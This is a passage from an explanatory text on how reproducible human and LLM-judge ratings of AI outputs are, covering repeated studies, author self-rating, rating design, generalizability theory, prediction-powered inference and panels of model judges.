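Based on the repeats so far, Belz and colleagues class values up to about 10 as good, from 10 to about 30 as medium, and higher ones as poor. The average here is 25.85, which is medium, but the three sources ranked in the same order as in the original study. Chance alone would preserve an order of three one time in six. The new raters scored all three sources lower, but not by equal amounts. The system was 0.24 points behind the human-written questions in the original and 0.53 points behind in the repeat. The repeat therefore supports the claim that the system is better than the older one, but gives weaker support to the claim that it is nearly as readable as human writing.

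The coefficient can also look good when the ranking changes. If the colleagues in the running example give A 4.90 and B 4.84, the coefficients are about 1.0 and 2.6, both excellent, but A now ranks above B. At an average near 4.9, a coefficient of 10 corresponds to a change of 0.39 points, almost five times B's original lead. In the 2025 overview, Belz and colleagues say they have never seen excellent coefficients when the repeat study ranked the systems very differently. That may be because published comparisons usually involve systems further apart than two versions of one assistant. When nearly every answer gets a 5, a repeat study can easily produce similar averages, so we learn little from the similarity.

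### Five-point studies that other laboratories repeated

Feng and colleagues (2021) ran the five-point study with the worst coefficient. Four people rated how informative meeting summaries were, some written by humans and the rest by six systems. Two laboratories repeated the study with four raters each, and the average coefficient across the three studies was 55.52. Huidrom and Belz (2025) report all the averages in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, which show that the two repeats differed from the original study in different ways.

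One repeat kept the original order for 18 of the 21 pairs of summary sources. The other kept it for 12, about what chance would produce, and put the human-written summaries third. Yet when the formula is applied to each repeat separately, the one that better kept the order has the worse coefficient, about 71 compared with 52. Its raters agreed with the original about the human-written summaries (4.60 and 4.70) but were much harsher on the machine-written ones, and the weakest system's score fell from 2.92 to 1.53. That repeat is reliable for finding the best system, but it and the original study lead to opposite conclusions about whether the weakest system was acceptable.

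An earlier survey, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), adds four criteria rated on five-point scales from a study by Qader and colleagues.

| Study and criterion | Raters per study | CV* | Order of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao: readability | 5 | 25.85 | Kept |
| Feng: informativeness | 4 | 55.52 | Mostly kept in one repeat, lost in the other |
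| Qader: grammatical correctness | 19 | 15.09 | Changed |
| Qader: no redundant information | 19 | 19.11 | Changed |
| Qader: semantic adequacy | 19 | 20.40 | Changed |
| Qader: coverage of information | 19 | 34.04 | Changed |

None of the six results falls in the good range. For the study by Qader and colleagues, the rank correlations between the original and the repeat were about 0.2 to 0.5, even though 19 people took part each time. Only one participant rated each text, so a harsh or careless rater could affect a system's score with no second rating to offset it.

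Three papers are too few to show how well five-point ratings generally replicate, but they do show that different raters scoring the same texts, with the same scale and instructions, can produce averages that differ by most of a point. A published average of 4.9 is therefore less certain than the statistics from a single panel suggest.

### Which studies reproduce better

The 2025 overview covers 26 repeated experiments from three years of ReproNLP. Fourteen of them had panels of at least seven raters, and 13 of those had coefficients below 23. In the other, which had a coefficient of 84.78, raters counted the facts in a text that contradicted the data. Of the 12 experiments with smaller panels, eight had coefficients above 23.

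Some small panels produced repeatable results. A study by Lin and colleagues used three raters for each of three criteria, and its coefficients ranged from 2.83 to 9.89. Its raters chose from only three scores (0, 1 and 2). Of the nine best results, all with coefficients below 11, seven came from experiments that offered at most three options. But one of the other two experiments used a seven-point scale with 60 raters and had a coefficient of 3.44. A yes-or-no check of scientific definitions by two raters had a coefficient of 58.71. Deciding whether a definition contains an error is difficult, and Belz and colleagues suspect that demanding judgements reproduce less well whatever the scale.

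The overview also compares direct judgement, such as five-point rating, with relative judgement, such as pairwise comparison or ranking. The average coefficient was 23.06 for ten experiments with direct judgement and 16.35 for 11 with relative judgement. This difference is weak evidence against five-point ratings because it depends on two experiments, the check of definitions and the study by Feng and colleagues. Without them, the direct average falls to 14.5, below the relative one. The median is also lower for direct judgement, at 18.2 compared with 20.5.

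The two kinds of coefficient also measure slightly different things. Several of the relative experiments used forms of best-worst scaling, in which the scores add up to about zero across the systems. A harsh panel therefore can't lower every system's score, whereas the new raters in the study by Yao and colleagues did.

These patterns are associations among a few studies, and some of the studies' features tend to occur together. The large panels were often crowd workers making simple choices between two texts, while the small ones often made harder judgements on longer scales. Three experiments measured whether a text preserved the meaning of its source. Two used relative judgement and had coefficients of 4.11 and 6.15, while the third used a slider from 0 to 100 and had a coefficient of 29.86. But the repeats of the first two had 120 and 180 raters, compared with six for the slider, so the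 number of raters could equally explain the difference. The averages also mix experiments with one repeat and experiments with two, whose coefficients are not strictly comparable. Two raters and a five-point scale look like a risky combination, but there isn't enough evidence to tell how much each contributes to the risk.

### Studies that nobody can repeat

The experiments above are a favourable selection because someone was able to rerun them. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how ReproHum looked for experiments to repeat. ReproHum began with 177 papers that mentioned human evaluation and participants. It dropped those without a new evaluation, those that would cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments, and those that needed rare specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

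Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers contained enough public information for a repeat. The team wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many couldn't help, most often because they had left the (usually graduate) position in which they did the work and nobody had kept the files. The team got enough detail to continue with 20 papers, which contained 28 experiments. The companion survey checked the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers and found the necessary materials for one. A sample of 20 is too small to estimate the percentage precisely, but the result makes it very unlikely that most studies are repeatable.

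The team then chose six experiments to run, but five turned out to have flaws. Problems across the experiments it examined included reporting mistakes, script errors and researchers intervening by hand during a run. The team had planned to compare new results with the published ones, but decided instead to correct and standardise each experiment, run it twice, and compare the two new runs.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2026) audited, on a larger scale, what papers leave out. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Annotation tasks include any job in which people label, rate or write text, so the figures cover more than ratings of AI answers.

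| | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of raters reported | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Guidelines good enough for a repeat | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Measure of agreement reported | 34.5% | 42.0% | 39.8% |
| Authors named as the raters | 6.7% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Source of raters not reported | 13.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Reporting has improved, but most tasks still lack usable guidelines and a measure of agreement. Some tasks have no agreement to report because they used only one rater. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less about quality control than papers that used them to build datasets. Repeating a study also requires the texts that raters saw and details of how those texts were presented. This helps to explain why a third of tasks pass the audit's test but only about one paper in 20 passed ReproHum's.

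The 9.4% figure for author rating is probably too low. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that authors who rate model output often don't say so, because evaluation papers are particularly likely to omit where their raters came from. If authors did the rating in every task that gave no source, the share would be 19%. It could be higher still, since a paper that mentions "two experts" may mean two of its authors. The figure is also uncertain because papers are evidently vague about who did the rating. On that question, the language model matched the agreed human coding in only 59% of test tasks, and two human coders matched each other in 66%.

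### Repeating a self-evaluation

Belz distinguishes reproducibility from *repeatability*, which is how closely results match when the same people repeat the same procedure. QRA++ lists whether authors were among the raters as one of the conditions that define an experiment, so replacing the authors with outside raters makes it a different experiment. If the outside raters score the answers lower, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the authors were generous or the outsiders missed something that only an expert would see.

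If the two authors in the running example rate again, they will already know that B came out ahead, will have published that result, and may recognise individual answers. Nobody can recruit a second panel like them, because no one else built the assistant.

*Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022) contains a rare test of author rating. In 2020, Dušek and Kasner built a system that checks whether a computer-written text matches the data it describes. They took 200 cases in which their system disagreed with an existing label and decided which of the two was right. They did not write down their instructions or record who judged which case. For the repeat, the researchers wrote instructions, shuffled the cases, and had the two original authors and two new people each judge all 200. Each count below is for a pair of people, with half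 of the cases drawn at random from each person's judgments.

| Verdict, out of 100 cases | Authors in 2020 | Same authors again | Two new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant texts: authors' system right | 45 | 48 | 44 |
| Restaurant texts: existing label right | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| WebNLG texts: authors' system right | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| WebNLG texts: existing label right | 51 | 38 | 59 |

On the restaurant texts, the authors closely reproduced their own counts, and the new raters reached the same conclusion by a smaller margin. On the WebNLG texts, which cover more varied facts, the existing labels originally beat the authors' system 51 to 42, and the new raters gave the labels a larger lead. When the authors repeated the comparison themselves, their system led 40 to 38, though seven cases are missing from those counts.

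This could be favouritism, but the system gained nothing in absolute terms, and the new instructions may have changed what counted as right. Errors in which a faulty text passed as correct rose from 8 in 2020 to 25 when the authors repeated the work and 28 with the new raters. The two later counts are close, which suggests that the original rule had existed only in the authors' shared understanding and that even they could no longer apply it two years later. The raters assigned verdicts and error types rather than five-point scores, but a 4 for "mostly solves the problem" depends just as much on unwritten rules.

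Some figures can vary when a study is repeated, even with the same raters. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter examined three rounds in which the same three people marked errors in computer-written basketball reports. The average number of errors per text was consistent between rounds, but the figures for types of error and individual systems varied more, and comparing systems is usually the reason for such a study.

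A model that rates its own answers does not remember the first study unless someone puts it in the prompt, so in this respect it is easier to reuse than an author. However, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, warn that companies can retrain or retire closed models at any time, which makes later comparisons invalid or impossible. Suppose the assistant's model gives its answers an average of 4.7, and a year later the provider offers only a successor, which gives the same answers an average of 4.4. The successor may be stricter or better at finding mistakes, or self-preference may have inflated the first average. In any case, the second score is not a self-rating, because a different model wrote the answers. The successor could write and rate new answers, but that would be a study of a new system.

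Several parts of a self-evaluation can still be repeated if the team keeps the questions, answers, instructions and individual scores:

- Anyone can recalculate the averages and the agreement between raters, which would catch errors in scripts.
- New people can rate the saved answers. They can't reproduce the authors' point of view, but they can show whether B's lead depends on it.
- Other language models can score the saved answers, even after the original model has gone.
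- If the original judge's weights are public and the team recorded the exact version and settings, the same judge can score them again.

A repeat study can collect new answers from A and B only while the underlying model remains available. Without new answers, it can check the ratings of the old ones but not whether the assistant would do as well if it answered again.

### LLM judges as referees

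When two repeats of a study contradict each other, a third would help, but human panels are expensive. Huidrom and Belz tried language models instead. They took three published studies, each with one repeat that agreed with the original and one that didn't, and gave the original raters' instructions to groups of language models. Each group had as many models as the original study had raters per item. Huidrom and Belz treat a repeat as less likely to be accurate if all the groups disagree strongly with it but agree strongly with one another and with the other repeat.

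In the study by Feng and colleagues, the scores from nine groups of LLMs correlated with the original averages at 0.89 to 0.97 and with one repeat at 0.94 to 0.98, but with the other repeat at only −0.15 to 0.06. Even a panel with unusual tastes should agree somewhat with everyone else, so Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error in that repeat matched scores to the wrong texts. Someone can check the files for such an error.

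However, the near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The nine groups of four were all drawn from the same six models, so any two groups shared at least two members and were bound to agree to some extent. Much of the correlation also comes from the human-written summaries, which the original raters and the LLMs both scored far above the rest. Without them, the LLMs' correlations with the original raters' scores fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6. All nine groups still chose the same best system as the original raters, so that choice is probably right, but they ranked the other systems much less reliably.

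ReproNLP adopted the method in 2025 for three conflicts. In the yes-or-no check of scientific definitions, the LLMs' ratings clearly supported the original. In a study of two summarisers, they supported the original and one of its two repeats, but the LLMs' average ranks for the two systems were 1.33 and 1.35, so close that this support is little more than chance. The third conflict, over the study with the slider, stayed unresolved. The LLMs' scores were closer to the repeat, but their ranking of the systems was slightly closer to the original.

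LLMs used to arbitrate between human studies can't settle what the right average score is. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the groups of LLMs gave the weakest system between 3.03 and 4.13, compared with 2.92 from the original raters and 1.53 from the repeat that the LLM ratings supported. How well LLMs can judge the order of the systems also depends on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* compared 11 models with human annotations in 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied with the property being judged and the expertise of the human raters. Huidrom and Belz (2025) similarly argue in *Ask Me Like I’m Human* that without human ratings it is hard to predict whether an LLM judge will work in a new setting. Arbitrating between human studies partly avoids this problem, because human ratings are already available for checking the LLMs. A self-evaluation that hasn't been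 repeated has only its authors' ratings for that check.

LLMs and the original raters may also agree because they make the same mistake. If a colleague who opens the software is the only rater to notice a missing menu, the rule of siding with the majority would discredit the colleague's ratings.

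## How can a small team make its own ratings more trustworthy?

The two authors in the running example can't become outside raters, but they can fix much of their study with a few extra days' work. In the original version, nearly every score was a 5, the authors agreed no better than chance, and B led by only 0.08 points. A better version starts with work done before anyone reads an answer.

### The comparison, redesigned

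The team first writes down its claim, that version B solves customers' problems better than version A, and how it will test that claim. It will score both versions' answers to 50 questions drawn at random from last month's customer requests. The main result will be B's average score minus A's, and the team will call B better only if the 95% confidence interval for that difference lies above zero.

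Publishing a dated plan like this before collecting data is called *preregistration*. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions that such a plan can answer, including how the researchers select outputs, how much statistical power the sample gives them and what the raters see. Once the plan is published, the team can't quietly add a criterion that favors B. Many teams do only part of this. For example, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested advice on bacterial vaginosis, fixed its criteria and statistics before formal scoring but did not register a protocol, so readers can't verify the timing. Preregistration also doesn't improve a poor criterion.

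Next, the team describes each score and adds a sample answer for it. The table shows these descriptions and sample answers for the question "How do I reset my licence key?" The correct procedure is to open the Account page in the settings, press Reset and restart the program.

| Score | Description | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Solves the problem and leaves nothing to work out | "In Settings, open Account, press Reset and restart the program." |
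| 4 | Solves the problem, but the customer must work out a small step | "Press Reset on the Account page, then restart." |
| 3 | Points the right way, but most customers would need more help | "You can reset the key in Settings." |
| 2 | On the subject, but no help with the problem | "Keys sometimes stop working after an update." |
| 1 | Wrong, so the customer loses time or does damage | "Open the Licence menu and press Reset." (There is no such menu.) |

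These descriptions divide the old 5s into two groups, which should relieve some of the crowding. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend checking facts one at a time, so that smooth wording has less influence on the score. The team would check each menu and step in an answer against the software before choosing a score.

A trial round shows where the descriptions are unclear. Elangovan and colleagues describe a method with three stages: raters pick out ambiguous cases, the researchers add some to the instructions as examples, and then the real scoring begins. Even "Is there a dog in this image?" needs such examples, since raters may ask whether a wolf counts. The trial should use answers to questions outside the 50, because scoring the answers that shaped the criteria would bring back the bias described earlier. The instructions must also be short enough for raters to remember. Sample answers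 help two people apply the same rule, but customers may judge the answers by a different one.

A script then gives all 100 answers random codes, shuffles them and stores the key in a file that nobody opens until the scores are in. It also deletes B's closing offer of more help, which would identify B without affecting whether an answer solves the problem. Each author scores both versions' answers to every question, so a harsh author lowers both versions' scores. After scoring, the authors can test the masking by guessing which version wrote each answer. About 50 correct guesses out of 100 would be expected by chance. A total of 85 would mean that the style gave B away, and the paper should report that. Masking doesn't stop the authors from filling gaps in an answer from their own knowledge of the software.

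The authors save their scores separately before discussing anything, and calculate agreement from those scores. They can still discuss disagreements afterwards to catch plain mistakes, as long as they keep both sets. Suppose the 200 separate scores come out like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 3.86 |
| Version B | 3 | 5 | 14 | 40 | 38 | 4.05 |

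B now leads by 0.19 points. It also has a larger share of answers scoring 5, 4 or above, 3 or above, and 2 or above, so it would lead however the points on the scale were spaced. Readers can check this only because the team printed the full distribution. The paper should also give raw agreement, weighted kappa and a confidence interval for the lead. The interval takes more work and is discussed below.

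### Planted flaws and repeated answers

The distribution shows that the authors use more of the scale, but not whether they notice small faults. They can test this by planting small flaws in some answers. A few weeks after the main scoring, each author receives another batch of 40 answers they have already scored. Twenty are unchanged, and the other twenty each contain one flaw added by the other author or by a script.

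*BabelJudge* (2026), which tests LLM judges, creates such flaws by cutting off the last sentences, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, deleting names or padding the answer with repeated sentences. Padding makes an answer both longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. For the software assistant, the most useful flaws are probably a missing step, which tests whether an author fills gaps from memory, and a menu name that doesn't exist.

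Suppose an author's score falls for 12 of the 20 damaged answers and for 3 of the 20 unchanged ones. The author noticed roughly half of the flaws, since some of the 12 scores would have fallen anyway. This estimate is rough because only 20 answers were damaged. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%.

The size of the fall helps to interpret small differences between versions. If a missing step lowers an answer's rating by 0.8 points on average, a version that repairs this flaw in 5 of its 50 answers raises its average rating by 0.08 points. B's original lead could therefore reflect five repaired answers or no real improvement.

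The batch can also include harmless changes, such as a new layout or a paraphrase, that shouldn't affect the score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) includes 516 such changes, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also lengthens or shortens answers without changing their quality. These tests suit an LLM judge better than an author, who may remember the original answer. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing LLM judges, found that more accurate judges were often better at detecting real damage but not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant changes, so a team needs both kinds of test.

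Planted flaws measure sensitivity only to the flaws someone thought to plant. If both authors wrongly believe that a menu exists, neither will plant that error or notice it. Raters who know the batch contains flaws may also read more carefully than they did the first time.

Re-scoring unchanged answers shows how consistent each author is. If the team re-scores both versions' answers to ten of the questions, it can also see how often each author's preference between A and B changes. Suppose that 12 of the two authors' 20 preferences shift by one point and 8 stay the same. The average squared change is 0.6. Each of the two occasions contributes half of that, so the variance due to the occasion is 0.3. Re-scoring can't reveal a bias that an author brings to both occasions.

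### Comparing answers that tie

If the two authors' combined scores for A and B are equal on 20 of the 50 questions, the authors can compare those answers in pairs, choosing at random which side each answer appears on and allowing "no difference" as an option. If they prefer B in 9 pairs, A in 4 and neither in 7, the result leans towards B, but chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 about a quarter of the time.

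If the team compares tied answers side by side, it should report the result separately and say in the plan that it will compare only ties. Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is good enough for customers. It also weakens the masking, because a difference in style is much easier to recognise side by side.

### More raters or more answers?

B's lead of 0.19 points could be luck in several ways. The 50 questions may happen to suit B, the two authors may like B more than other people would, or they may have scored differently on another day. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests and examinations, estimates how much each source contributes and then predicts how accurate other designs would be. For B's lead, the formula is

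variance of the lead = Q/q + R/r + D/(q × r) + O/(q × r × t)

where q is the number of questions, r the number of raters and t the number of times each rater scores each answer. Q is how much B's true lead varies between questions. R is how much raters differ in their general preference for B. D covers lasting disagreements about particular questions, and O the changes when the same rater scores again.

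Suppose the first round and the re-scoring give Q = 0.40, R = 0.02, D = 0.30 and O = 0.30. For 50 questions and two authors who each score once, the variance is 0.008 + 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.024. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.155 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −0.11 to 0.49, so the team can't call B better under its own rule.

| Design | Total ratings | Standard error of B's lead |
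|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2 raters | 200 | 0.155 |
| 50 questions, 2 raters, each scoring twice | 400 | 0.150 |
| 100 questions, 2 raters | 400 | 0.130 |
| 50 questions, 4 raters | 400 | 0.126 |
| 200 questions, 2 raters | 800 | 0.116 |
| 50 questions, 8 raters | 800 | 0.110 |
| 100 questions, 4 raters | 800 | 0.102 |

Scoring everything twice helps very little. Adding questions and adding raters help about equally at first, and adding some of both works best. With only two raters, the raters' contribution to the variance, R/r, stays at 0.010 however many questions they score. The standard error therefore can't fall below 0.10, and a lead of 0.19 would never quite be distinguishable from zero.

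R is the smallest of the four numbers but matters most, because only adding raters reduces it. With two authors as the raters, there is only one comparison from which to estimate it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a similar problem with three language models as raters. The estimate for how much they differed in severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A team with two raters should probably try several values of R and check whether its conclusion still holds.

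The team could also treat its authors as the only raters it cares about and drop R from the formula. This lowers the standard error to 0.118, but the team can then make claims only about which version these two people prefer, not about other raters.

The formula above is for comparing two versions. A team that wants to find its weakest individual answers needs a reliable score for each one, and adding more answers doesn't make those scores more reliable, though adding raters does. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a generalizability coefficient measures this kind of reliability as the intraclass correlation does, but can account for several sources of error at once.

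Kishore uses the coefficient to plan ratings by LLM judges. The data are artificial, so the true errors are known. Three simulated models scored 120 students' written requests to a professor from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the prompt and five runs of each combination of model and wording. When a model repeated its ratings with the same prompt, alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. But the coefficient for one rating was only 0.74 once the choice of model and prompt counted as possible sources of error. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

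*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data. Three LLM judges decided whether each of 141 chatbot responses was safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, judges' disagreements about particular responses for 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The largest design, with eight repeats, cut it by only a further 5% and cost 120 times as much.

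But the best way to spend a budget depends on the task. On a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, Messing found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the obvious first step. A small trial is enough to show where most of the variance comes from in a team's own task.

Generalizability theory deals with random error and can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Kishore built such a bias into the artificial data by making every model reward length. Averaged over all the prompts and models, the scores still correlated at 0.88 with the simulated human raters' scores and had almost the same mean. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text, and found that model scores rose by an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. A team without outside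 ratings can't run that comparison.

### Correcting many scores with a few outside ones

A small team may be able to afford 50 outside ratings, though not 2,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap ones. For an average score, the method is simple and resembles an older technique from survey sampling:

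corrected mean = average internal score on the large set − average of (internal score − outside score) on the small set

The small set shows how far the internal scores are off, and the formula subtracts that error from the large set.

Suppose a model from another company, more capable than the one behind the assistant, scores 2,000 of B's answers to customers, and the average score is 4.60. The team pays an outside support technician to score another 50 randomly chosen answers. On these 50, the technician's average is 4.20 and the model's is 4.65, so the model scores 0.45 points too high. The corrected average for the 2,000 answers is 4.60 − 0.45 = 4.15.

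The 95% interval is

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of (internal − outside) / n + variance of internal scores / N)

where n is the size of the small set and N that of the large one. If the model's scores and the differences both have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.36/50 + 0.36/2,000), or about 0.17. If the technician's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 50 outside ratings alone would have a margin of 0.25. It would take about 110 outside ratings to be as precise as the combination.

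The gain depends on how closely the internal scores correlate with the outside ratings. The numbers above imply a correlation of 0.75. If it were 0.2, the margin would be 0.27, wider than if the team ignored the model's scores. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the internal scores by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the outside ratings. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, so it does essentially no harm. Crowded scores are also useless because they barely distinguish one answer from another. If a judge gives every answer a 5, the corrected mean is 5 − (5 − 4.20) = 4.20, the same as the mean of the technician's ratings alone.

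The authors' scores can replace the model's. If the authors score 100 answers and the technician scores 20 of them, the other 80 are the large set. With the same spread and correlation as before, the margin is about 0.29, compared with 0.39 for the technician's 20 ratings alone.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used the method on a larger scale to estimate what percentage of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 searches to 30 human ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points. Judgements on 3,000 searches would have reduced it nearly as much, because having only 30 human labels limited any further gain. In a live system, 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements identified the best of three versions, and a test on real customers confirmed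 the order. The model's judgements alone could not separate the versions because they were too generous to all three. The gain may be larger or smaller for five-point ratings than for these relevance judgements.

A model is of limited help in rating its own answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its ratings with trusted ones cannot reduce the number of trusted ratings needed by more than half.

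The method makes no assumption about how good the internal scores are, but it makes strong ones about the outside sample. The answers in that sample must come from the same population as the rest, and random selection is the safe way to ensure this. Suppose the model overrates answers about installation by 0.2 points and answers about billing by 0.8, and customers ask about each equally often. The true correction is 0.5. If the technician knows only installation and skips the billing questions, the team will subtract 0.2, and its corrected mean will be 0.3 points too high, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that if the chance that a rating is missing depends on the quality being measured, every method they tested is biased, including using the outside ratings alone.

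They also warn against using the same outside ratings both to tune the judge and to measure its accuracy. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt until its scores match the technician's 50 scores, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 2,000, and the interval will be too narrow. The team has to finalize the prompt before the technician's scores arrive or get a second set of outside ratings.

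The corrected mean estimates what this technician would have given all the answers. If the technician is unusually harsh, the mean will be too low, and the interval doesn't account for that. Dividing the 50 answers among several outsiders would help and wouldn't require more ratings. The team still wouldn't learn whether customers could follow the advice, because technicians aren't customers.

### Panels of models

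If a team can't get even 50 outside ratings, it can ask several models from different companies to score the answers and then average the scores. This reduces the effect of self-preference. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, averaging the ranks from all eight judges would cut the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference from 2.94 places to 0.37. Leaving the model being rated off the panel removes its self-preference. The team should also leave off closely related models, since some judges favour those models' answers as strongly as their own.

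A cheaper option for a team with only one judge is to split each overall comparison into separate comparisons on single criteria. When Yang and colleagues did this, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average without any change to the models, though most of the bias remained.

Panels are much less effective against errors that the models have in common. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people for each item. Kohli measured how many independent judges the panel was worth with

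effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding judges could never raise it above about 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, though independent judges would have done that less than once.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made errors independently. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

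People disagreed about many of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it chose the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to what the team needs.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to panels. According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible, because a panel can beat a typical judge without beating the best one. A small team without human ratings can't tell which judge is best, so it still has a reason to use a panel. Two or three models from different companies give most of the benefit. At the correlation Kohli reports between judges, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and nine to only 2.2.

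Even when the nine judges in Kohli's study agreed completely, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

### Reporting forms

Readers can judge these precautions only if the paper describes them, and forms are available to help authors report the details. Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for recording one experiment in which people evaluate the output of language systems. Each datasheet covers one set of comparable systems and one experimental design, with any number of criteria. The team in the running example therefore needs one datasheet, and would need another if it later tested a voice assistant with different raters.

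The datasheet's questions cover who the raters are, what training they had, how the researchers chose the outputs, what the raters saw and how the researchers processed the responses. A team can answer most of these before the study, so the datasheet can also serve as the plan the team publishes at the start. The team can also use it to disclose that the raters built the system, a fact often missing from papers that evaluate models.

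Studies of health advice from chatbots have a separate guideline, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D deficiency in children, CHART stresses complete reporting of the model's identity, the reference standard, the saved responses, any potentially harmful answers, and how the researchers developed the prompts and asked the questions.

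Some details of how a test was run can't be reconstructed afterwards. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, on visual field defects, followed CHART by recording model identifiers, access routes and testing dates during the study. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* includes the completed checklist as a supplement, so readers can see where to find each item. The software team doesn't have to use CHART, but it could adopt the same habits in an afternoon.

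Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) caution in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* that reporting checklists guide writing and that a completed one doesn't certify a good study. For example, a team can truthfully report that two developers scored their own system, with the labels showing, on questions they chose themselves. Readers will then know how much to discount the scores, but reporting these details doesn't make the scores any better.
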